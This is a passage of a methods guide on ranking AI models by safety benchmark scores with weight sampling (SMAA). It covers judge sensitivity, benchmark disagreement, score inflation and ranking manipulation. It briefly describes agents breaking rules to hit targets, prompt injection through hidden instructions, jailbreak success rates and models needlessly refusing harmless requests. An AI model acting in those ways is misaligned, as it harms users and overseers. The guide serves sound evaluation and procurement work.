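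| 2 points | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 points | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 5 points | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

A and B hold up better because each leads by more than five points at its own central weights.

Many safety tests have a standard error larger than one point. For example, if a model answers 88% of 400 prompts acceptably, the standard error is 1.6 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1,060 prompts.

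The factor applies only at the central weights, so someone who has stated their own weights needs a new calculation. At the service manager's weights, C leads A by 0.7 points, and with errors of one point, the probability that C is really first is 0.75.

### Sampling scores and weights together

To include score errors in the whole analysis, the analyst draws a new score table along with each weight vector:

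1. For each criterion, draw an error that all the models share. For each model, draw an error of its own. Add both to the measured score.
2. Draw a weight vector, independently of the scores.
3. Rank the models and update the tallies as before.
4. After the last draw, calculate the rank acceptabilities and central weights.
5. Hold the weights at one model's central weights, draw new score tables, and count how often that model comes first. Repeat for each model.

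The fifth step is to calculate the confidence factors. R Documentation's *SMAA confidence factors* describes a function that calculates them from sampled score tables and the central weights.

Score errors also affect rank acceptability. C's first-rank acceptability would fall from 4.8% to 1.8% if A's benign-request score were two points higher, and rise to 8.0% if that score were two points lower. A's first-rank acceptability would vary only between 55.0% and 63.8%.

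Step 1 separates shared errors from individual ones because they have very different effects. A strict judge that takes three points off every model's jailbreak score, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged. If ρ is the correlation between two models' errors on the same criterion, and σ is the standard deviation of each error, the error in the difference between their weighted sums has a standard deviation of

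σ√(2(1 − ρ)(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²))

When errors of three points have a correlation of 0.8, C's confidence factor is 0.81, compared with 0.62 when the errors are independent. Wrongly assuming independence therefore makes the choice look riskier than it is. In *Using SMAA-2 method with dependent uncertainties for strategic forest planning*, Kangas, Salminen and colleagues (2006) found that ignoring correlations markedly weakened the support for the decision in a forestry case, where errors in the basic data and in future timber prices affected all the management plans in similar ways.

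Correlated errors can also do harm, because they add up across criteria instead of partly cancelling. This can happen if a provider changes one model without notice and all its scores shift together. With one-point errors that are perfectly correlated within each model, C's factor drops from 0.88 to 0.80.

Tervonen and two colleagues compared ten groups of lifts for a planned office building by simulating 21 traffic situations, with the same passengers in all ten designs. The errors in the performance criteria had correlations between 0.8 and 1, so they sampled the errors from a multivariate normal distribution, which preserves the correlations. *Two ways to handle dependent uncertainties in multi-criteria decision problems* (Lahdelma, Makkonen and Salminen, 2009) compares this approach with drawing directly from the simulated results.

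For language models, it is often easier to resample the prompts directly. If the organisation has the result for every prompt, it can repeatedly draw a random set of prompts, with replacement, and recalculate all the models' scores on that set. Because every model gets the same prompts in each draw, this method includes the shared errors without estimating a correlation.

### What to do when the confidence factor is low

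Tervonen advises against choosing an option with a low confidence factor, and suggests collecting more accurate data if the option looks attractive. In the lift study, half of the ten designs were eliminated because their confidence factors were low. There is no standard cut-off. A model may have a low factor because it has a close rival, so a low factor does not mean the model is bad.

*Classifying efficient alternatives in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis using cross confidence factors* proposes a way to find that rival and decide where more measurement would help. The analyst calculates how often each model comes first at another model's central weights. At C's central weights, with errors of three points, C comes first 62% of the time, A 33% and B 5%, so new tests should concentrate on A and C.

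The weights show which tests to repeat. Benign requests have 0.69 of the weight at this point and account for 88% of the variance in C's lead. Halving the error on benign requests would raise C's factor from 0.62 to 0.74, while halving it on both other criteria would raise the factor only to 0.63.

More testing may not be worthwhile. If A and C remain within a point or two of each other at the weights the organisation cares about, choosing the worse one makes little difference on these criteria, and the organisation can decide on price or speed.

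### Errors that more prompts cannot fix

The calculations above assume that the errors average out to zero. Safety scores can also be wrong in ways that persist however many prompts the testers use:

| Source of error | Example | Effect of more prompts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | A model happens to get unusually easy prompts | Shrinks with the square root of their number | More prompts and repeated runs |
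| Judge bias | The judge counts vague replies as harmful | None | Human checks, and several judges or wordings |
| Different meanings | One privacy test measures leaks, another measures help with spying | None | A test that matches the harm, or separate criteria |

Even random error can be larger than it looks. Gautam and colleagues repeated an eight-scenario Norwegian safety test ten times for each setup. For models with their safeguards intact, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. The second gap is small largely because the two averages share nine runs. If the runs are independent, the ten-run average itself typically differs from the long-run average by nearly three points.

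### How much the judge matters

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested whether the wording of a judge model's instructions changes the scores. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, then classified the same answers under 12 sets of instructions. The sets differed in whether the judge had to assess each claim separately and whether it was described as an expert, with three wordings of each combination. All 12 used the same definition of harm.

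DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording alone, with the structure and the judge's role unchanged, moved it by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. Across the six models, the rate for copyright requests moved by up to 39.6 points, but no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it could account for about 10 points of the 12-point change in the average overall rate. An enquiry service with little exposure to copyright claims could remove most of this variation by excluding copyright requests.

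The models' rankings varied less than their rates across the 12 sets of instructions. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two sets had a mean of 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe under every set. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6, which had similar rates, was much less certain.

A weighted sum, however, depends on the size of the gaps between models' scores as well as their order. DeepSeek V3 trailed GPT-4.1 by 10.1 points under one set of judge instructions and by 32.3 under another. A stricter judge lowered scores most for models with many borderline answers, so the effect does not cancel out when models are compared. An analyst who samples only an error shared by all models would miss this.

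Zhang had no human labels, so the study does not show which instructions were most accurate. Each model answered each request only once, and the judge was one of the six models under test. Rankings were less stable in a supplementary experiment with three judges, with an average tau of 0.74. But one judge, GLM-5, received only the instruction wordings that had produced the highest harmful rates in the main experiment, so those wordings may explain its apparent strictness.

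Deniz and colleagues rescored all the aiXamine tests with two general-purpose judges and report near-perfect agreement on the nine scores for each model. A, B and C are therefore less likely to hold their positions because of one judge's quirks. But two judges can share a bias, and averaging several tests can hide disagreements about individual answers.

Judge bias can be dangerous even when it doesn't change the ranking of models. Gautam and colleagues compared judges of different sizes with GPT-5. Of the cases GPT-5 rated severe, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or acceptable, while the two largest local judges did so for about 10%. Differences in how high or low the judges scored overall largely cancelled out when the researchers compared models. Changing the auditor, the model that writes the test questions, did affect the comparisons. A very strong auditor made all the safe models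 fail so often that the differences between them almost disappeared.

### How much the choice of benchmark matters

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 models on four benchmarks for agents (models that can use tools and take actions). AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench measures whether agents break rules to meet a target.

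The rankings showed no sign of agreement. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.10, with a *p*-value of 0.94. These results for four of the models show how far they diverged:

| Unsafe results | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
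| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. Random error is unlikely to explain this, because the rankings from AgentDojo's four best-covered work settings agreed closely with one another.

The study is weaker evidence that safety benchmarks contradict each other. The four benchmarks cover three different risks, and a model can refuse to help criminals but still be easy to trick. InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing to the ranking, because ten of the 11 models with complete results resisted all 50 attacks and the other failed only once. GPT-5.4 was both the judge for AgentHarm and one of the models tested on it.

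The disagreement between the two prompt-injection benchmarks is more worrying for a buyer. The same three models failed every attack on one and resisted every attack on the other. A table with a single "prompt injection" column would therefore give opposite impressions of these models depending on which benchmark it used.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, chose five benchmarks that should be more alike because all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer (the judge with its instructions, scale and threshold). They ran 13 open models on every set of prompts and scored the answers with every scorer, giving 25 combinations of prompts and scorer.

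Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 points, respectively). The researchers call this comparison suggestive because it held for only eight of the 13 models. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer rated 97.4% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

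The safest and least safe models changed rank little. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest, and two models with their refusal training removed were always among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more, and one tuned for finance moved across nine rank positions. The models on a buyer's shortlist are probably more like those in the middle, because earlier checks have removed the obviously unsafe ones.

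Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, the correlation between the privacy ranking and the rankings for other harms averaged 0.69, so a benchmark's privacy ranking was more like its other rankings than like another benchmark's privacy ranking. The researchers matched categories by name, so prompts in matching categories may describe different problems.

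In the running example, the data protection officer's choice of B rests on its privacy score, which partly measures leaks of personal details. The privacy prompts in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study include requests for help in obtaining other people's information. A model could handle one of these risks well and the other badly, so the officer should check which one the service faces. The study used fairly small open models with one answer per prompt, so its correlations may not apply to A, B and C.

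The format of a test can affect scores as much as its subject does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same items. Measured scores were higher on the open-ended versions, by 4.8 points on a bias test and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The scoring methods also differed, so these gaps reflect the whole procedure, not a change in the models' behaviour. In the study's main experiment, which covered six models and four benchmarks, the estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, too wide to show whether such a score was useless or highly reliable.

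Some benchmarks partly measure general ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 models with up to four billion parameters. Judges often scored an answer 0.5, halfway between harmful and safe, because it was irrelevant or made no sense, so an incompetent model can get half marks for safety without refusing anything. Such answers were more common when the prompts were complex or the writing was poor, and the rankings changed substantially depending on how the researchers counted them. A multiple-choice bias test had the opposite error, giving one model a score close to zero because it often wrote words instead of choosing a letter.

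### Sampling the choice of benchmark

If several benchmarks are reasonable measures of the same criterion, the analyst can sample among them too. Before each draw of the weights, the analyst picks one benchmark at random for each criterion and takes every model's score from it, so the scores stay comparable. The analyst can pick the judge and its instructions in the same way, then add the random errors.

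Suppose a second privacy benchmark gave A 80, B 72 and C 84. These scores are invented. With the original scores on the other two criteria and no random error, the first-rank acceptabilities would be:

| Privacy scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiXamine | 59.3% | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Invented second benchmark | 40.3% | 5.0% | 54.7% |
| Each benchmark in half the draws | 49.8% | 20.5% | 29.7% |

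A looks like a fairly safe choice in the combined row, but C leads if the second benchmark measures privacy better. The separate rows therefore need to appear beside the combined one, as they do when stakeholders belong to opposing camps.

A more basic objection is that sampling benchmarks equally gives weight to invalid ones. If one benchmark measures the relevant harm and four do not, the four bad ones get 80% of the influence, and publishing another bad benchmark would increase that share. The resulting percentage would look like uncertainty about the models, but the problem is that most of the tests are unsuitable.

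The objection is sound where benchmarks measure different things, but much weaker where they differ only in arbitrary details. Sampling suits Zhang's three wordings of the same instructions, because nobody has a reason to prefer one. AgentHarm and AgentDojo should be separate criteria instead, because obeying malicious requests and following hidden instructions are separate risks, and stakeholders should be able to decide how much each one counts.

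Screening can remove some unsuitable benchmarks before the sampling. A benchmark on which nearly every candidate gets the same score cannot help choose between them. Gautam and colleagues also checked whether their test could distinguish a model from a copy with its refusal training removed. With reliable judges and auditors, a random run of the original scored higher than a random run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. They stress that passing this check does not prove that a test measures safety in real public services. People who know the service still have to read the prompts and a sample of the judged answers, and decide whether a failure on the test resembles a harm a resident could suffer.

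If an organisation is unsure which benchmark is right, it can run the weight sampling once for each benchmark that passes the screening, instead of assigning probabilities to the benchmarks. This is similar to the specification curve Gringras used, which repeats an analysis under many defensible combinations of choices and shows all the results. The main curve covered 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers. If the same model leads in every run, the choice of benchmark does not matter for that decision. If the leader changes, the organisation knows which measurement it has to settle before it can choose.

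## Ways to manipulate the ranking and how to guard against them

Suppliers, the staff who draw up the shortlist, the analyst and the stakeholders each control part of the calculation, and many of the changes they could make look harmless. For example, whoever chooses the privacy benchmark can pick one that favours their preferred model. The effects below are calculated from the running example, not taken from real cases. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations use the original 0 to 100 scales and sample the weights evenly.

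### Duplicate candidates

A supplier can offer the same model under two names, or a colleague can list it twice because two cloud services sell it. Suppose A appears twice with identical scores. The copies tie for first place under any weights that would have put A first. If the analyst splits each tie equally, each copy gets 29.7% and B leads with 35.9%, although no score or weight has changed. If the analyst counts both copies as first, each keeps 59.3%, but the first-rank column adds up to 159.3% instead of 100%, which reveals the duplicate.

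Real duplicates are harder to spot because two tests of the same model rarely give identical scores. If one copy scored 0.1 points higher on every criterion, it would rank first wherever A did, and the other copy would never rank first. Pairwise winning shares help reveal copies that split A's first places, because B would then have the most first places but lose to the original A under 63.0% of weight vectors. As in plurality voting, a leader that loses most of its pairwise comparisons is a reason to look for similar candidates splitting the vote.

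Steinle thought GPT-3.5 might have taken first places from GPT-4 in DecodingTrust. GPT-3.5 scores higher than GPT-4 on six of the eight characteristics, so it is a rival rather than a near-copy. Steinle also expects adding one model to matter less when the list is long. That is reasonable for a typical new model, but a copy of the leader halves the leader's share however many other models there are.

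On public leaderboards where users compare answers from two anonymous models, a copy helps the model's producer instead. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that each copy gets its own random set of votes, which gives the producer another chance of a lucky result. In the paper's simulations, based on data from the platform Arena, some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. The same thing can happen in a score table if a supplier submits several near-identical versions and the organisation keeps the one that scores best. The higher of two scores is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of five is 1.16 above.

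Hays and colleagues propose making each producer rank its own models in advance. No model can then receive a higher score than one its producer ranked above it, so a copy that scores well by chance gains nothing unless the producer had already ranked it first. A buyer can simplify this rule by asking each supplier to name one model before testing and including only that model in the comparison.

Sometimes several versions need to stay on the list. In aiXamine, for example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-9B differ by at most 2.0 points on each of the nine criteria. The analyst can count such a pair as one model, report its share of first places, and let the organisation choose between the two on price or speed. Merging can also mislead, so the organisation has to fix the rule for merging before it sees the scores. A and C together would have 64.1% of first places, but almost all of these belong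 to A.

Some methods are designed so that repeated entries do not affect the ratings of other entries. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes one from game theory, called Nash averaging. Pairwise winning shares on a fixed scale already have this property.

### Weak candidates that help a favourite

Model D is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that scores 91.9 on jailbreak robustness, 76.9 on privacy and 72.4 on benign requests. Model A dominates D, so if the original scales are kept, adding D does not change the first-rank acceptabilities of A, B and C.

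Under min-max scaling, adding D raises A's first-rank acceptability from 27.6% to 37.6% and lowers B's from 66.2% to 57.6%. D has the lowest score on benign requests, so the range on that criterion grows from 12.1 to 22.0 points, and A's scaled score rises from 0 to 0.45. Someone who favors A can therefore raise its first-rank acceptability by nominating a model that nobody would choose.

Fixed endpoints prevent this. Removing dominated models before scaling would also work against D, but not against a weak newcomer that has the best score on one criterion.

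Expected rank can be manipulated by adding copies of a model, even on a fixed scale. In the original list, B has an expected rank of 2.18 and C has 2.30. D beats B under 48.0% of weight vectors and beats C under 39.3%, so each copy of D pushes B down further than C. With two copies of D on the list, C moves ahead of B, with an expected rank of 3.08 compared with B's 3.14.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in public leaderboards built from users' votes. The usual statistical model for those votes in effect uses the Borda count, which orders models as expected rank does, so adding irrelevant models can move others up or down. The paper suggests barring the submission of many similar models at once, and also tests a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The formula roughly halved the largest gain from this tactic but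 slightly raised the average gain.

An organisation can check for this effect by leaving out each candidate in turn and recalculating the results. If the order of two serious candidates depends on a model that has no chance of being selected, the report should give the order with and without that model. Recording who nominated each candidate, and why, makes the tactic riskier.

### Inflated scores

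A developer can raise its model's scores without making the model safer in use, for example by training it on the test prompts. This table shows what five extra points would do for C:

| Change to C's scores | Equal-weight average | First-rank acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 4.8% |
| 5 more on privacy | 84.2 | 7.2% |
| 5 more on jailbreak robustness | 84.2 | 12.6% |
| 5 more on benign requests | 84.2 | 17.6% |
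| 5 more on all three | 87.5 | 37.8% |

Five extra points count the same on every criterion under equal weights, but under sampled weights C gains most from them on benign requests, because the people closest to choosing C already care most about those. C's central weights are 0.69 for benign requests and only 0.06 for privacy. Publishing central weights therefore helps buyers but also shows developers which test to work on. With five extra points on all three criteria, C would lead, ahead of A with 34.0%.

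C's developer could also gain without cheating. Suppose loosening the model's safeguards raised its score on benign requests by five points and lowered its jailbreak robustness score by five. C's equal-weight average would stay at 82.5, but its first-rank acceptability would rise to 11.4%. A minimum standard for jailbreak robustness limits how much of it a developer can trade away.

Deniz and colleagues publish their datasets and scoring scripts, which lets other researchers check the results but also makes it easier for developers to train models on the test prompts. Providers can test a model privately on the aiXamine platform, or make a result private afterwards, so a provider could test several versions and show only the best. Nothing suggests that any provider has done this.

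If a model scores much higher on published prompts than on new versions of the same prompts, it may have been trained on the test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on 3,691 original and paraphrased questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no public model moved more than three places. Models deliberately trained on test material did move sharply, so the check can detect cheating. The flagged questions came mostly from tests of general ability, so the result may not hold for safety tests.

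The paraphrases have to stay secret too, because a developer could train on them. A buyer can write some of its own prompts, keep them unpublished, and test each model through an ordinary customer account so the supplier can't provide a special version for the test.

### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated the smallest number of benchmark tasks a developer would have to train each model on to put it in first place. They used 22 models on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else.

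| Rule for combining tasks | Median for MMLU, of 57 | Median for BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. It was the hardest rule to rig on both benchmarks. A developer can rig the mean score by picking the tasks with the most room for improvement, because a few very large gains make up for small deficits on the other tasks. To rig mean win rate, the developer's model has to overtake strong rivals on most of the tasks.

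The medians describe a typical model, but developers whose models are already near the top have the most to gain. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place under the mean score by training on at most five subjects, compared with 5% under mean win rate. Both figures are rough because there were only 22 models. The researchers proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to manipulate mean win rate can be computationally hard in general, but this offers little protection in practice because standard software solved every case they tried.

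A weakness of mean win rate is that it depends on which models are on the list. This is partly why the benchmark project HELM, which had used mean win rate, chose the mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025. A rule that discourages training on the test can therefore encourage adding models to change the ranking.

These results do not carry over directly to sampled weights. SMAA counts ranks, as mean win rate does, but it counts them after adding up the weighted scores. A large gain on one criterion can therefore still make up for losses on others. An organisation also has far fewer criteria than MMLU has subjects, so one criterion may be enough. Applying the study's assumption of a perfect score to C shows how the result depends on the criterion:

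| C scores 100 on | Points gained | C's equal-weight average (A has 86.50) | First-rank acceptability of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak robustness | 9.8 | 85.77 | 31.0%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Benign requests | 12.1 | 86.53 | 41.2%, 23.4%, 35.3% |
| Privacy | 30.6 | 92.70 | 16.7%, 6.1%, 77.2% |

A perfect jailbreak score puts C first only with sampled weights, and a perfect benign-request score puts it first only with equal weights. So neither method is consistently harder to manipulate, even for one model in one small example.

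### The analyst's choices

An analyst who knows the scores can make any of the three models win without altering a single number in the table:

| Model the analyst wants | Choice that puts it first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original percentages, three criteria | A is first in 59.3% of draws |
| B | Min-max scaling, three criteria | B is first in 66.2% of draws |
| C | Original percentages, all nine aiXamine criteria | C is first in more than 60% of draws |

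The last figure follows from the pairwise results on nine criteria. C loses to A in 18.9% of draws and to B in 19.2%, so it must beat both in at least 61.9%. There is a reasonable argument for every choice in the table, which makes the bias hard to prove afterwards. The analyst could also make B lead either by entering privacy as two columns or by using Dirichlet parameters close to zero.

When two models are close, an analyst can also manipulate the ranking by repeating the random draws until the preferred model leads. For example, if C had a perfect jailbreak score, it would lead B by only 0.5 percentage points, and with 10,000 draws, about 28% of runs would put B ahead by chance. Using more draws or calculating the areas exactly prevents this.

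A report that gives only one set of results, with no dated reason for the scale or the weight distribution, deserves suspicion. When the organisation records its criteria and minimum standards in advance, it should therefore also record the scale, the weight distribution, the number of draws, the random seed, and the index it will use to choose a model. Someone else can replace the models' names with codes until the analyst has fixed these settings. This helps less when the scores are public, because the analyst may recognise a model from its scores.

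Registering the settings in advance can't prevent a bad choice, and the analyst can't anticipate every problem. If the analyst later finds a good reason to change a setting, the report should show the results with both the old and new settings. Publishing the score table and the program also lets a sceptical reader try other settings.

### Stakeholders who exaggerate

Stakeholders can overstate a priority to get the model they want. Gordienko and colleagues cite the 1970s Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers broad classes of rules for combining people's preferences. It shows that, with three or more options, there are situations under any of these rules in which someone can gain by misreporting their preferences, unless one person decides everything.

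In the running example, a small exaggeration by one of the two people can change which model ranks first. The average of their true weights puts A first. The data protection officer's true weights are 0.15 on jailbreak robustness, 0.60 on privacy and 0.25 on benign requests. If the officer instead states 0.10, 0.65 and 0.25, the average puts B first by 0.4 points. The officer then gets the model that ranks first under both the officer's true and stated weights.

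The service manager, who prefers A to B, can respond by stating weights of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55 instead of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, which puts A back in first place. The manager has then understated the weight of the criterion that matters most to the service, and the average no longer reflects what either person wants.

Sampling separately around each person's priorities limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating. With half of the draws from each person's ordering of the criteria, B comes first in 52.0% of draws. If the officer claimed to care only about privacy, B would win all of the officer's half, but its total would rise only to about 59%, because the claim can't affect the other person's draws.

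Constraints on everyone's weights are easier to exploit. A supporter of A could propose giving jailbreak robustness at least 21% of the weight, which sounds modest for a safety criterion but would eliminate B. Before anyone accepts a proposed constraint, the analyst should show the group how it changes the results and say who proposed it.

Stakeholders will find it harder to know which way to exaggerate their weights if the analyst collects them before showing anyone the scores. The analyst can also ask stakeholders to choose between pairs of invented models and check whether their choices fit their stated weights. A mismatch may be an honest mistake, since people often find it difficult to set weights, so it is a reason to talk with the stakeholder rather than discard their answers.

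### Checking a chosen set of weights

An organisation may still publish a ranking based on one set of weights, and readers may wonder whether it chose them to get that ranking. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, measure a ranking's stability as the share of the weight space that produces it:

stability = volume of the weight vectors that give the ranking / volume of all acceptable weight vectors

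A ranking has low stability when only a small share of the possible weights produces it, and this may be a sign that the weights were cherry-picked. For example, CSMetrics ranks computer science institutions by combining two citation measures. As the weight on one measure goes from 0 to 1, the top 100 departments appear in 336 different orders. A weight of 0.3 puts Cornell 11th, but only 0.3% of the possible weights produce that exact order. The most stable order, produced by 2% of the weights, puts Cornell 10th and requires a weight of about 0.61.

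Any exact order is rare when the list is long. If all 336 orders were equally common, each would have a share of about 0.3%, so that figure is less damning than it sounds.

The partial credit that Chen and Jagadish give to similar rankings, in their 2026 extension of this measure, deals with the problem. Each possible ranking contributes its share of the weight space multiplied by e^(−*d*), where *d* is its distance from the published ranking. If *d* is the number of pairs of models in the opposite order, one reversed pair earns a credit of 0.37 and two earn 0.14. In the running example, this gives:

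| Published ranking | Whose weights give it | Exact stability | Stability with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | Equal weights | 50.1% | 59% |
| B, A, C | Data protection officer | 25.5% | 40% |
| C, A, B | Service manager | 3.7% | 26% |

The service manager's ranking gains the most because it differs from the most common ranking only in the order of A and C. But swapping those two changes the winner. If only the winner counts, the stability of C's win is C's first-rank acceptability, which is 4.8%.

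A share as low as 4.8% of the whole weight space does not show that the service manager chose the weights dishonestly. Suppose the manager would accept any weights within 0.05 of the stated ones on jailbreak robustness and privacy, with the remaining weight going to benign requests. C comes first in 86% of that smaller region. A low share of the whole space is a reason to ask for an explanation, but the share of a region that someone can defend is better evidence of whether the result depends on finely adjusted weights. The person defending the region should set its limits before seeing the result, or they could shrink it until the favourite looked stable.

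The percentage also depends on how the analyst measures the space of possible weights. Asudeh and colleagues treat a set of weights as a direction and measure angles, whereas SMAA usually samples weights that add up to 1. In the comparison of A and B on jailbreak robustness and privacy alone, A wins for 79.2% of weights by SMAA's measure and 83.6% by angle.

Asudeh and colleagues also propose using their method to find the most stable ranking within an acceptable range of weights. Chen and Jagadish use stability only to test a given ranking, which is safer here because an organisation that searches for stable weights is choosing them after seeing the scores. Neither measure detects manipulation of the score table, since both take the candidates, criteria and scores as given.

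### Is sampling harder to manipulate than fixed weights?

The case for sampling is that nobody can pick the one set of weights that favours their model. With fixed weights, the data protection officer can make B win and the service manager can make C win. But sampling brings in other choices that affect the result:

| Possible manipulation | Fixed weights | Sampled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one convenient set of weights | Can change the winner | Not possible |
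| Picking a convenient weight distribution | Not possible | Can change the leader |
| Adding a copy of the leader | Other models' scores and order stay the same | Can change the leader by first places |
| Adding a dominated model on a fixed scale | Other models' order stays the same | Can change the order by expected rank |
| Changing the scale without converting the weights | Can change the winner | Can change the leader |
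| Inflating a score | Can change the winner | Can change the leader |

Fixed weights are also easier for outsiders to challenge. A council member can see that privacy has a weight of 0.05 and object to it. They are unlikely to notice that changing a Dirichlet parameter from 1 to 0.5 reduced A's lead over B from 23 percentage points to 6.

Sampling weights is harder to manipulate than using fixed weights only if the organisation has already set the candidates, criteria, scales and distribution. Otherwise, it gives a determined analyst more ways to manipulate the ranking, and they are harder to see. An honest analysis under those rules can also show who would prefer another model, which a single set of weights can't do. Pairwise winning shares on a fixed scale are the safest figures to rely on because adding candidates doesn't change them. They still depend on the scores and the weight distribution,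 so the organisation should let supporters of the losing models rerun the calculation before it chooses.

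## Turning the results into a deployment or release decision

An analysis that passes these checks produces a table of percentages, and the organisation still has to make the decision. Tervonen advises against taking the results of such methods literally in most practical applications and treats them as a starting point for deeper analysis. In the lift study, SMAA narrowed ten designs to four workable ones, one of which was clearly the best compromise.

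### Shortening the list

A model can be dropped from the list if it never ranks first under weights that anyone involved would defend and is not a safe compromise. C remains on the list despite its small share of first places because the service manager's weights favour it.

If everyone in an organisation gave privacy at least a fifth of the weight, C could never come first. It would still be second for many people, but it could trail the best model by up to 21.7 points, compared with 12.4 for A. A would be the safer compromise, and the organisation could drop C. The invented model that scored 45 on both criteria also never comes first, but the organisation should keep it because its largest loss is the smallest of the three.

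A model that misses first place by less than the error in its scores should also stay until someone has retested it.

### Finding the question that decides

The central weights show that supporters of the remaining models, A and B, disagree about how much jailbreak robustness matters. A's central weights are 0.48 for jailbreak robustness, 0.28 for privacy and 0.24 for benign requests, while B's are 0.10, 0.46 and 0.44. Both sets split the remaining weight almost evenly between privacy and benign requests. A scores higher than B when the weight on jailbreak robustness is above about 0.21, almost regardless of how the rest is divided. To choose between them, stakeholders therefore only need to decide whether 47 points more jailbreak robustness is worth about 12 points less on both privacy and benign requests.

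Few people can judge how much a gap in points matters, so the analyst should convert the scores into counts of events. At the tested rates, 15 of every 1,000 jailbreak attempts would succeed against A and 486 against B. Of every 1,000 harmless requests, A would refuse 177 and B 56. The privacy gap is an average over four different tests and can't be converted as simply, so stakeholders should see the result of each test.

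The number of needless refusals and successful jailbreaks also depends on the service's traffic. Suppose it receives 10,000 harmless enquiries and 20 jailbreak attempts a month. A would refuse 1,210 more harmless enquiries than B, and about nine more jailbreak attempts would succeed against B. Leaving privacy aside, A is the better choice if one successful attack does more harm than about 130 needless refusals. This threshold is probably lower in practice, because the benign-request tests include harmless questions that sound dangerous, which residents seldom ask. A short trial with real enquiries would give a better estimate.

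At their stated weights, the data protection officer answers no to the question and the service manager answers yes. The manager must then decide whether 5.6 more points on benign requests are worth 8.3 fewer on jailbreak robustness and 9.3 fewer on privacy. Under the manager's weights, C scores only 0.7 points higher than A, so the manager would lose very little by accepting A.

The officer's answer could change if the measured scores are slightly off. If B's true leads on privacy and benign requests were each four points smaller than measured, the boundary would fall to about 0.15 and the officer would be indifferent between A and B. If they were four points larger, the boundary would rise to about 0.26. Retesting the two models on these two criteria may therefore be quicker than debating values at length.

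### Decide, test, divide or refer

What to do next depends on why the question is still open:

| Situation | Next step |
|---|---|
| Everyone gives the same answer, and it holds across the likely errors in the scores | Choose the model |
| The answer changes within those errors | Retest the scores that affect it most |
| People disagree because they have different uses in mind | Consider a different model for each use |
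| People disagree about the same use | Refer the question to whoever has authority over it |

Deploying several models can serve a divided group better than deploying any single one. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) studied about 89,000 Arena votes, cast in 116 languages on 52 models, in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. The best single ranking gave the model that won the vote at least a 70% chance of winning in only 10.3% of votes. Voters agreed much more within a language than across languages. The researchers then looked for portfolios, small sets of models in which at least one serves each user well enough. Their six-model portfolio covered twice as many votes as the top six models in the single ranking.

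A simple way to build a portfolio is to pick the model that covers the most users, then the one that covers the most of those left, and so on. The same procedure works on sampled weights if a model "covers" every weight vector at which it is within, say, five points of the best model. In the running example, A covers 77% of the weight space and B covers the rest. The better of the two is never more than 2.8 points behind C.

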